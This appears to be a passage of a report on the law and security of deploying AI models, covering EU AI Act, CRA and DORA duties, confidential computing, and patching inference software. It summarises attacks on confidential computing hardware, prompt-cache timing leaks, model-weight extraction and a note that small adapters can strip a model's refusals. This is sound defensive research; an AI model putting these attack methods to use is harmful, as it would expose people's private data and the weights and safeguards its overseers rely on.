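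Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of old claims, it uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The test is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a small adapter can remove a model's refusals with too little computing power to make its publisher a provider of the model.

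Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that buys a general chat application and uses it to price health insurance would meet the last condition, even if it didn't change the model's weights.

The original provider then loses that role for the system, but must help the new provider. In the omnibus, the European Union specified that this help consists of technical documentation, information about known limitations, and targeted access for testing. An original provider can avoid the obligation by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of AI products for general use therefore have a good reason to say so in their terms.

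A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. The omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. Free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement unless they are general-purpose models. Read literally, this would require the creator of an open-weight general-purpose model to sign an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded copy, including companies it doesn't know about. A public licence might count as the agreement, but most don't cover technical access.

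### Products and online services

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), makes manufacturers responsible for the security of "products with digital elements". Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The Commission approved guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects the supervising authorities to follow it.

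The main test for software is where it runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a program that users obtain and run on their own systems is a product, while one they only access remotely is not. A desktop program with a model inside it is therefore a product if a company sells it in the EU, and so is Google's on-premises Gemini. Bedrock and an API to Claude are not products. The distinction makes some sense, because customers who have installed a program need its maker to supply fixes, while the operator of an online service can patch its own servers. The EU regulates the security of cloud services through a separate law, the NIS 2 Directive.

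A remote model can still be part of a product. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide, sets out three conditions: the processing happens at a distance, the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing, and the manufacturer designed the processing or had it designed under its responsibility. OpenAI's phone app probably meets all three, so the model behind it would be within the CRA's scope, but not when it is reached through a browser. A start-up whose app calls OpenAI's API probably fails the third condition, because it didn't design the model.

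The insurer's assistant is exempt from the CRA in all the arrangements the insurer is considering. The law firm CMS gives a claims-management application, built by an insurer for its own operations, as an example of software outside the CRA. The assistant would no longer be exempt if the insurer included it in a phone app for policyholders.

The CRA may not cover weights supplied on their own, because it defines software as computer code and a weights file consists mainly of numbers. A package that combines the weights with an inference server is clearly software, but a creator could argue that the weights alone are data. That argument is plausible, though accepting it would leave the component that determines most of the product's behaviour outside the CRA.

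### Open-source releases

Supplying software free of charge does not by itself exempt a company from the CRA. Free and open-source software gets special treatment, but according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the source code must be public and the licence must let everyone use, modify and redistribute it. Many open-weight models may not qualify. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission to use the model. It is also unclear what counts as a model's "source code", since creators often publish the weights without the training data or training code.

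Software that does qualify is generally outside the manufacturer rules if nobody charges for it. But a supplier can still place free software on the market, in the legal sense, by using it to make money from other products or services. This might apply to a creator that releases open weights to attract customers to its paid API. However, Orrick also reports that a free "community version" of a paid product doesn't count as placed on the market. The two rules are hard to reconcile for a company that gives away one model and sells access to a better one.

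The CRA sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use without selling it as a product. A foundation that maintains an inference server could be one. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. According to CMS, a steward that supplies development infrastructure must also report severe incidents, and one that contributes engineers must report exploited vulnerabilities. The CRA exempts stewards from fines.

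### Exploited flaws and support periods

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, which matters more to deployers because they may need to act on the information.

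The reporting duty covers products sold before the CRA takes full effect, and Addleshaw Goddard points out that it continues after support ends. A manufacturer has to report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. It must still deal with the flaw, and it must tell the component's maintainer unless the maintainer already knows or no longer exists.

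The 24 hours start when the manufacturer is reasonably certain of the exploitation. ENISA's reporting platform opened without a field for recording that time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so manufacturers have to use their own records to prove when they became reasonably certain.

It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the CRA, which defines one as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition is broad enough to include jailbreaks, but a manufacturer could hardly report every new prompt that works. A jailbreak that exposes another customer's data fits the definition much better than one that only makes the model write something rude.

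Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Five years is long for an AI model, and a manufacturer might argue that customers replace models sooner. The CRA also lets manufacturers fix only the latest version if users can upgrade free of charge and without additional cost. This rule usually suits a word processor better than an AI model, because a new model can behave differently in every task and a deployer may have to repeat all its tests. The law does not make clear whether the expense of retesting counts as an additional cost.

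Security updates are usually exempt from being treated as substantial modifications, but not if they change the product's purpose or introduce unforeseen risks. A substantially modified product is legally a new product and requires a new conformity assessment. Retraining a model to close one weakness could open another, so the manufacturer would need to check for new weaknesses before relying on the exemption.

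### DORA's contracts and exit plans

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers "ICT services", meaning digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. A rented model fits that definition. Under Article 28, the insurer remains fully responsible for its legal obligations whatever it outsources. It must keep a register of its ICT contracts and assess each supplier before signing a contract with it.

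Article 30 requires every ICT contract to describe the service, name the countries where the supplier will process and store data, and set service levels. The contract must also guarantee that the insurer can get its data back if the supplier fails, and oblige the supplier to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. These requirements give the insurer a stronger position than ETSI's recommendation on cloud contracts does, because the insurer can't lawfully accept standard terms that omit them.

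Stricter rules apply if the service supports a "critical or important function", one whose disruption would materially harm the insurer's finances or the continuity of its services. The contract must then include rights of inspection and audit, notice periods and a transition period. The insurer also needs a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how to move the data. Claims handling is probably such a function, but whether the assistant supports it in this sense depends on what happens when the assistant is unavailable. If handlers could read the files themselves for a week, the insurer can argue that the lighter rules apply, but this argument weakens as it employs fewer handlers.

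The plan has to include more than a contract clause, because no notice period in a European contract could have prevented the same-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. An insurer with a tested replacement could have switched to it, but one with only a contractual right to a transition period would have been left without an assistant, despite having a legal argument.

EU supervisors also directly oversee the ICT suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, included AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. The insurer therefore benefits from official scrutiny of AWS if it uses Bedrock, but has to rely more on its audit rights if it uses Anthropic's own API.

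The contract should also name the exact model. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations and found that none addresses, from the customer's side, whether a service runs the model the customer is paying for.

### California, New York and South Korea

In the US, the most specific duties come from states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models must publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

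Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a weak rule, because stolen weights can't be recovered once copies have spread, and a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt. The EU Code's five-day reporting deadline doesn't depend on an injury.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the future of this and other state AI laws is uncertain. Federal rules require companies listed on US stock exchanges to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of model weights could easily be material for a company whose value depends on its models.

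South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, distinguishes companies that develop AI from those that use it in their own products and services. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must manage risks throughout the system's life and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Operators of "high-impact" AI, such as AI used to screen loans, must manage risks and ensure human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), but the government announced it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

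### One breach under three arrangements

If an attacker exploits a flaw in the inference server and copies a week of the insurer's prompts, including doctors' letters, several deadlines could apply. Some come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

| Law or code | Who reports | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Insurer | Major ICT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of becoming aware |
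| GDPR | Insurer | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS 2 | Cloud provider | Significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| CRA | Manufacturer | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident in a product | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Code of Practice | Creator of a systemic-risk model | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after becoming aware |

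If the insurer uses the creator's own service (a), the creator is likely to discover the breach. As a data processor, it must tell the insurer without undue delay, and the insurer then reports to its financial supervisor and the data protection authority. The creator may also have to report under the Code. NIS 2 covers cloud services, and a model API plausibly counts as one, though the directive doesn't mention them. The CRA does not apply to the API.

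On Bedrock (c), AWS must inform the insurer and is clearly a cloud provider under NIS 2. Anthropic's position is less certain. It did not run the server that the attacker broke into, but if the attacker also reached the weights, the breach affects a model for which Anthropic has the Article 55 duty. Anthropic would depend on AWS to find out whether that had happened. DORA requires the insurer to keep track of important subcontractors, and it is also unclear whether Anthropic is one, since it supplies the model to AWS but does not run it.

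If the insurer runs open weights on its own machines (d), it has to notice the breach itself, and its deadlines under DORA and the GDPR stay the same. Whether the CRA required anyone to warn it about the flaw depends on who made the inference server. A company that sold the server as a product would have had to inform affected users once it knew of the attacks. A foundation acting as steward might have had to report the attacks, depending on the support it gives the project. If the insurer downloaded the server from a volunteer project with no company or foundation behind it, the CRA did not require anyone to warn the insurer.

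## Keeping weights and prompts confidential

Reporting deadlines start only after somebody has copied the doctors' letters. Access to the machine that runs the model determines who can copy them. The customer fears that the host or the creator will read its prompts, while the creator fears that a host or a customer will copy the weights, which are expensive to produce.

On the creator's own service, the customer takes the greater risk because the creator handles its prompts. The creator's weights are at risk from a host only if the creator rents its machines. If the customer buys the same service through a hyperscaler, the prompts also pass through a gateway. On Bedrock, both the creator and the customer face the full risk, because AWS holds a copy of Claude and receives the doctor's letter. When a creator licenses closed weights to run on the customer's hardware, the creator takes the greater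 risk because the customer could open the machine. The prompts stay on site, though the creator's software processes them.

An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has little reason to worry about stolen weights or exposed prompts. It still has to protect any version it has fine-tuned on old claims, because attackers can extract personal information from fine-tuned models. If it rents servers instead, their owner might be able to read the prompts and copy the fine-tuned weights.

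### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, so a thief who takes the disk can't read them. It offers little protection against a company that holds the key, such as a provider that keeps prompts to look for misuse. Encryption in transit protects data travelling between computers.

Encrypted traffic can still reveal information about a model's responses. Many services stream an answer one token at a time, each in its own encrypted packet, so the packet's size reveals the token's length. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that uses a trained model to guess text from these lengths. It reconstructed 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' traffic and inferred the topic of 55%. Padding the packets to a uniform size would hide the lengths.

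Encrypting data in use is harder because a processor normally needs unencrypted data to calculate with. While a model runs on an ordinary server, the prompt, the answer and the weights are unencrypted in memory, where an administrator with enough privileges can read them.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is the main technique for protecting data in use. Intel's version for cloud servers is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has added a confidential mode to its GPUs. A creator that wants to run its model on a hyperscaler's machine, without letting the hyperscaler copy the weights, could use it as follows:

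1. The processor sets up an isolated environment, usually a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the host's own software never has.
2. As the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software loaded into it, called the measurement.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
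4. The creator compares the measurement with the one it expects. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights. If the host has added a line of code that copies the weights to a disk, the measurements differ and the creator keeps the key.

A customer can make the same check before sending a prompt, then encrypt the prompt so that only the software inside the environment can read it. If the measurement also covers the weights, the report can help prove which model is running.

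Like the hash of a downloaded adapter, a matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the creator's server program logs every prompt, the measurement will still match. Somebody independent has to inspect the program first, so the creator has to let them see it.

The protection has to extend to the GPU, where most of the calculation happens. Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge* that data is encrypted as it moves between the processor and the GPU, while the GPU blocks outside access to its own memory instead of encrypting it. They also found a gap in servers where several customers share a group of linked Nvidia B300 chips. The host runs the software that routes traffic between the chips, and the customer's report covers neither that software nor its settings.

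### The cost on Hopper and Blackwell chips

On Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, Zhou and colleagues reported an overhead of under 7% for most language-model queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Figures for the newer Blackwell chips vary widely. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of about 1–3% on the B200 with well-configured software, but 30–40% with some standard configurations. Yin and Wang found that a B300 server lost 13–27% of its throughput.

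Both teams traced the slowdown to communication with the GPU rather than calculation. In confidential mode, the B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, but sending each command or small piece of data to a GPU adds a fixed delay. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sent about 181 commands per step, and it took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. When they bundled the commands into one, it took only 4% longer in confidential mode. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed on one workload by changing one setting.

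Faster chips make the fixed delay more noticeable. The same serving software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300. Both teams work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, and Yin and Wang ran their main benchmarks only once, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the explanation.

The claims assistant has relatively high overhead because it reads long files and writes short summaries. Asad and Grunseid list this kind of workload among the causes of the 30–40% losses. The main cause there is encrypted traffic between GPUs, so the insurer could avoid most of the loss by choosing a model that fits on one GPU. Fine-tuning a larger model would also have more overhead, since training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%.

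### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses these methods in a service for the public. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple introduced it in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Google supplies the machines, but Apple controls the PCC software, and Apple devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

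Apple requires PCC to process requests without keeping the data and to give nobody privileged access to a running machine. It also aims to prevent an attacker from targeting a particular user. To let outsiders check this, Apple promised to publish all the software and to give security researchers access to live machines in a research mode. An Apple user can't inspect the software personally, but benefits if any competent researcher does. Apple planned to add the full set of protections to the Google Cloud version gradually over a summer preview.

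Apple supplements confidential computing with a permanent ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the PCC fleet. It can add entries to the ledger but cannot alter old ones. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, Apple also bases attestation on at least two "roots of trust" from independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's signing system should not be enough to make an Apple device accept a false attestation.

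### Attacks since 2025

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) had already described an attack that exploits such a flaw to forge the signed report. For less than $1,000, the researchers built an interposer, a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always look the same when encrypted. The researchers could therefore compile a dictionary of encrypted values and work out a secret key used in attestation. With that key, they could sign a report for any software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer, while running the GPU workload unprotected.

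A later attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), falsifies the measurement. It uses an interposer, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes selected writes to memory disappear. The processor can decrypt the old data that remain but can't detect that they are out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave a backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and the TDX firmware then issued a valid report for it. They could also read another virtual machine's memory, though The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode, not in its stricter optional one.

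An attacker needs to visit the server only once, to install the DDRop device, and can do the rest through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the visitor could be a rogue technician or someone acting under a government order. A supplier could also install the device before delivery.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can break the isolation of AMD's SEV-SNP by diverting the security processor's memory traffic to a device the host controls. The start-up checks succeed, but the memory protections are never set up, so the host can read and change a customer's data and forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* presents a software attack that recovers traces of a confidential virtual machine's data from an AMD processor's cache.

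Even a genuine report doesn't guarantee that the data goes to the right machine. Attested TLS combines attestation with the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can let a customer verify a legitimate server and then redirect the connection to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack affects Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp.

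Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks differently from software attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that it still considers this type of physical attack out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors. But AMD assigned SKYFALL an official vulnerability number, and Intel publishes advisories about flaws in TDX's software. Some of those published in November 2026 were critical, according to Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026).

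Excluding physical attacks makes sense if the cloud company guards its buildings and the customer trusts it to do so. Confidential computing is still a large improvement for an insurer that mainly fears a hacker with remote administrator access. It offers much less to an insurer that distrusts AWS itself or worries that a foreign government could force AWS to cooperate. The exclusion is hardest to justify when closed weights run on the customer's hardware, because the creator wants to protect the weights from the customer, who has physical access to the machine.

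Some operators now verify that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept reports only from processors on an approved list. Apple's hardware ledger serves a similar purpose. These checks make it harder to pass off an attacker's computer as a trusted one. Confidential computing was meant to remove the need to trust the host, but these checks bring back some of that need because somebody has to guard the approved machines.

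### Leaks through shared prompt caches

A customer may be able to learn about another customer's prompt without breaking into any system. An inference server responds faster when it can reuse stored results, called a cache, from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. If customers share a cache, an attacker can guess how a prompt begins, send the guess and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with that beginning.

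Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 API providers in September and early October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used a second account to send prompts with the same first 95%, and compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

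An audit found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared caches across customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Perplexity. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for search, but not the chat models tested. Anthropic shared its cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation stated. The audit detected no caching for Claude on Bedrock.

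Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the problem with its embedding model. The audit's figures are therefore not a guide to the same providers today, but they are still evidence of how easily such sharing can go unnoticed.

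Recovering a whole prompt is much harder than testing a guess. Gu and colleagues couldn't do it in practice, partly because a match ends at the first wrong token and partly because each guess is itself cached. But PromptPeek, an attack described by Zhou and colleagues, reconstructed other users' prompts token by token by exploiting how open-source inference servers share caches and schedule requests.

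Gu and colleagues warn that prompts built from a known template may be easier to recover. The claims assistant's prompts follow such a template because they all begin with the insurer's standing instructions. An outsider would have to know the exact wording of these instructions, but the assistant adds them automatically for every claims handler. A cache shared within the insurer could therefore let an employee test whether a colleague had recently submitted a particular document. To prevent this on a rented service, the insurer could separate departments into different organisations. If it runs its own inference server, it has to configure the cache itself.

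Giving each user a separate cache prevents the leak between users. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve many of the speed benefits, but tests of an alternative called SafeKV suggest that separate caches can reduce throughput considerably. SafeKV shares only text that a detector classifies as harmless. Zhou and colleagues report that it blocked more than 94% of timing attacks on average and achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches. Its developers did not test it against an attacker who tries to fool the detector.

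Confidential computing may not solve this problem, because the attacker only has to time the responses. None of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed tested whether a shared cache inside a confidential environment still leaks.

### Security levels for model weights

The protection that weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, defined five security levels that are now widely used. According to a summary of the same name by the company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the team identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes security level 1 (SL1) as protection against amateurs and SL3 as protection against cybercrime groups or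 insiders. At SL5, a model's creator can plausibly stop a state that has made stealing the weights a top priority.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into a draft standard. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the standard, the creator keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", inside a network with no outside connections, and physically limits how fast data can leave them. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte file.

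The standard is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a leading AI company could adopt it within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement. Its main use case is a company that uses its models internally to automate AI research. The draft doesn't offer a way to protect the copy of Claude on Bedrock to this level, because customers could not call a model on a network with no outside connections.

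It does identify weaknesses in the hardware that a hosted service might use. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the CPU's confidential environment to isolate GPU memory and verify code. A successful attack on Intel's or AMD's protection could therefore expose the weights on the GPU too.

Customers can also learn something about the weights from a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that recovered one layer of several OpenAI models for less than $20, using the probabilities that the API returned alongside the text. Providers then restricted access to these probabilities. A competitor may not need the weights if it learns how the creator trained them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to this knowledge, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation.

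### Protections that customers can adopt alone

Cryptographic inference does not require trusting the hardware, because the server never has the readable prompt. With homomorphic encryption, the server calculates on encrypted data. With secure multi-party computation, several computers each receive a random-looking share of the data, and none can recover the prompt unless enough of them combine their shares.

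These methods are far too slow for the claims assistant. Zhou and colleagues report that a system called PUMA took about five minutes per token with a model of 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that rate, a 300-token summary would take about 25 hours. Only two of the eight cryptographic inference protocols they reviewed had run on a model with at least 7 billion weights.

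The insurer could also replace the claimant's name and address with placeholders before sending the text, and put the real details back when the answer returns. This hides explicit identifiers, but a rare injury and the date of an accident may still be enough to identify someone. Removing those as well would make the summary less useful.

Zhou and colleagues reviewed ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider: the eight inference protocols, GPUs with confidential computing, and zkLLM, which proves that a model ran correctly. All ten need the provider's cooperation. The only protections a customer could adopt alone were five ways of disguising prompts and a statistical test of whether the API serves the advertised model. An insurer that wants stronger protection on a rented service therefore has to choose a provider that offers it. If the insurer runs open weights, it controls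 the inference server and can set up confidential computing itself, but on rented machines the infrastructure provider must still make the feature available.

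## Patching the software that runs the model

Remote attestation can show a customer which inference server a machine is running, but the server may still have a bug that lets an attacker copy the doctors' letters. Somebody has to write a fix, and the insurer has to install it if the server runs on the insurer's own machines.

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its settings that lets someone do something the owner did not mean to allow, such as reading memory or running commands. A publicly known vulnerability usually gets a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, such as CVE-2026-7482. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A machine's exposure window runs from the day the vulnerability becomes public to the day the machine is patched. Some attackers may know about the vulnerability earlier, but after disclosure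 any attacker can learn about it. The patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the mistake.

The deployer controls only part of this window. If a project publishes a fix three days after disclosure and the insurer installs it 11 days later, the window is 14 days, and the insurer could have shortened it by at most 11 days.

### Who patches which layer

The GPU driver lets the operating system use the graphics chips. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and keeps it apart from other programs on the machine. The inference server runs inside the container and has a model loader that reads the model's files into memory. Requests pass through the gateway before they reach the server.

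The table names the party that installs each patch. The column for (e) follows Google's on-premises product.

| Layer | (a) Creator's own service | (b) Creator-run, bought through a hyperscaler | (c) Hyperscaler-run | (d) Open weights run by the deployer | (e) Closed weights on the deployer's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | Creator; owner of any rented machines | Creator; owner of any rented machines | Hyperscaler | Deployer; owner of any rented machines | Creator |
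| Container software | Creator | Creator | Hyperscaler | Deployer | Creator |
| Inference server | Creator | Creator | Hyperscaler | Deployer | Creator |
| Model loader | Creator | Creator | Hyperscaler | Deployer | Creator |
| Gateway | Creator | Hyperscaler for the login; creator for the rest | Hyperscaler | Deployer | Creator, if it supplies one |

A deployer that puts its own gateway in front of a rented model has to patch that gateway in every arrangement. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on internet-facing gateways built with LiteLLM, an open-source program. The attackers collected credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. Gateways attract attackers because they often hold the API keys for every model service behind them. The insurer could rent its model from Anthropic and still have its API key stolen through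 an outdated gateway.

Tools outside the main layers also need patches. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, which reports GPU usage, had a flaw that let attackers crash the monitoring without logging in. Hundreds of exposed GPU servers were vulnerable, according to *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026).

### Why loading a model can run code

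Opening a model file can be as risky as running a program. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and these instructions can call almost any function on the machine. They normally create arrays of weights, but in a malicious file they can run a system command as soon as the loader opens it. Attackers have used pickled models to steal credentials and take remote control of machines, as Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*.

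Some models also come with their own Python code. If a model uses a new kind of layer, other people's software needs code to compute it, and the easiest way for the creator to provide that code is to publish it with the weights. The popular transformers library runs such code if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts.

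The safetensors format removes the danger of pickle. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights as numbers. The loader copies these into memory and runs no code from the file. But the format doesn't protect a user who also turns on `trust_remote_code` for Python files in the same repository, and the loader itself can have bugs.

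To find out how common custom code is, Siddiq and colleagues collected the file lists of model repositories on five hubs, the sites where people share models. On Hugging Face, by far the largest, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) had code that might run during loading. The shares were 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. The other two hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, have only 42 repositories between them, all of which rely on custom code.

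These percentages probably understate how often people encounter the problem, because they count a famous model and an abandoned experiment equally. The study's example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open-weight models, which a user loads with `trust_remote_code` enabled.

The team then found that the loading process could reach 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files, and checked those with four scanners. Bandit flagged 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its individual findings were "assert" statements, which programmers use as sanity checks and which are rarely dangerous. Semgrep flagged 4.60%, and its most common finding was unsafe deserialisation, the category that pickle belongs to, which is more worrying but still a risky habit rather than an attack. YARA looks for known malware, but 83% of its matches on Hugging Face were with the signature of a 3D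 graphics format. The study is good evidence that tens of thousands of repositories run their own code at loading and that some of it is careless, but the insurer can't learn from it how many are malicious.

The hubs offer uneven protection. Siddiq and colleagues found that only Hugging Face scans every upload automatically, and that none of the five hubs fully isolates custom code while a model loads. They also examined more than 600 developer discussions and found many people who misunderstood the risk, believing that `trust_remote_code` only let the library read a model's description.

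The insurer should therefore choose safetensors files and leave the option off. If a model needs custom code, somebody has to read the code and pin the download to that version, so that the publisher's later changes aren't downloaded unnoticed. The insurer should also record a hash of each approved file, including code, and compare it at every load. This detects a file that an intruder has replaced in the local cache, one of the attacks the study describes, but not a file that was malicious from the start, like the poisoned adapter.

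### Applications on model hubs

Hubs also host applications, small web services that let people try a model in a browser. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They collected the applications' code, container images and metadata between September 2024 and December 2025. Their scanner applied fixed rules and traced how user input and secrets moved through the code.

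About one in seven applications (139,475) used an outdated development kit with known flaws that could let an attacker run code. The scanner also flagged 1,442 applications that might execute commands hidden in a user's input, and 936 that might leak credentials through publicly readable logs even though their developers had followed the platform's instructions for handling secrets. These flags are unconfirmed and would need a manual check. The team also found 27 applications with backdoors, some more than a year old.

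The platform that hosts an application evidently doesn't patch all of its software. The platform maintains the machines, but the application's developer chooses the kit, and anyone who duplicates the application copies its code. Backdoors spread this way, and an outdated kit can too. A claims handler who pastes a medical letter into a summariser on a hub depends on a developer the insurer has never heard of.

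### Three flaws and the people they affected

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that versions before 0.17.1 have a flaw, CVE-2026-7482, that lets outsiders read parts of the server's memory. On a working server, that memory can include prompts. Each server stays exposed until its owner updates it, so a flaw like this has no single time-to-fix.

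Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU, had a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) that let an attacker break out of a container. As a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full privileges. Before version 1.17.8, that helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, and an attacker could use one of them to make it load hostile code. On a machine shared by several customers, this could expose the other customers' data and models. Researchers from the security company Wiz demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin in July. Customers of cloud companies depended on those companies to install the update.

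A configuration error at Replicate, one of the platforms in the hub study, once put several applications on a shared network, according to Gu, Pu and colleagues. Someone who uploaded a malicious application could then steal other customers' private models or tamper with the models' answers. Customers could not patch this themselves, because only Replicate could separate the networks. The team later tested the isolation between applications on the three platforms and found no faults.

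### Counting open servers

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the network. Its local API requires no password, so anyone who finds the exposed port can use the models, load new ones and create copies.

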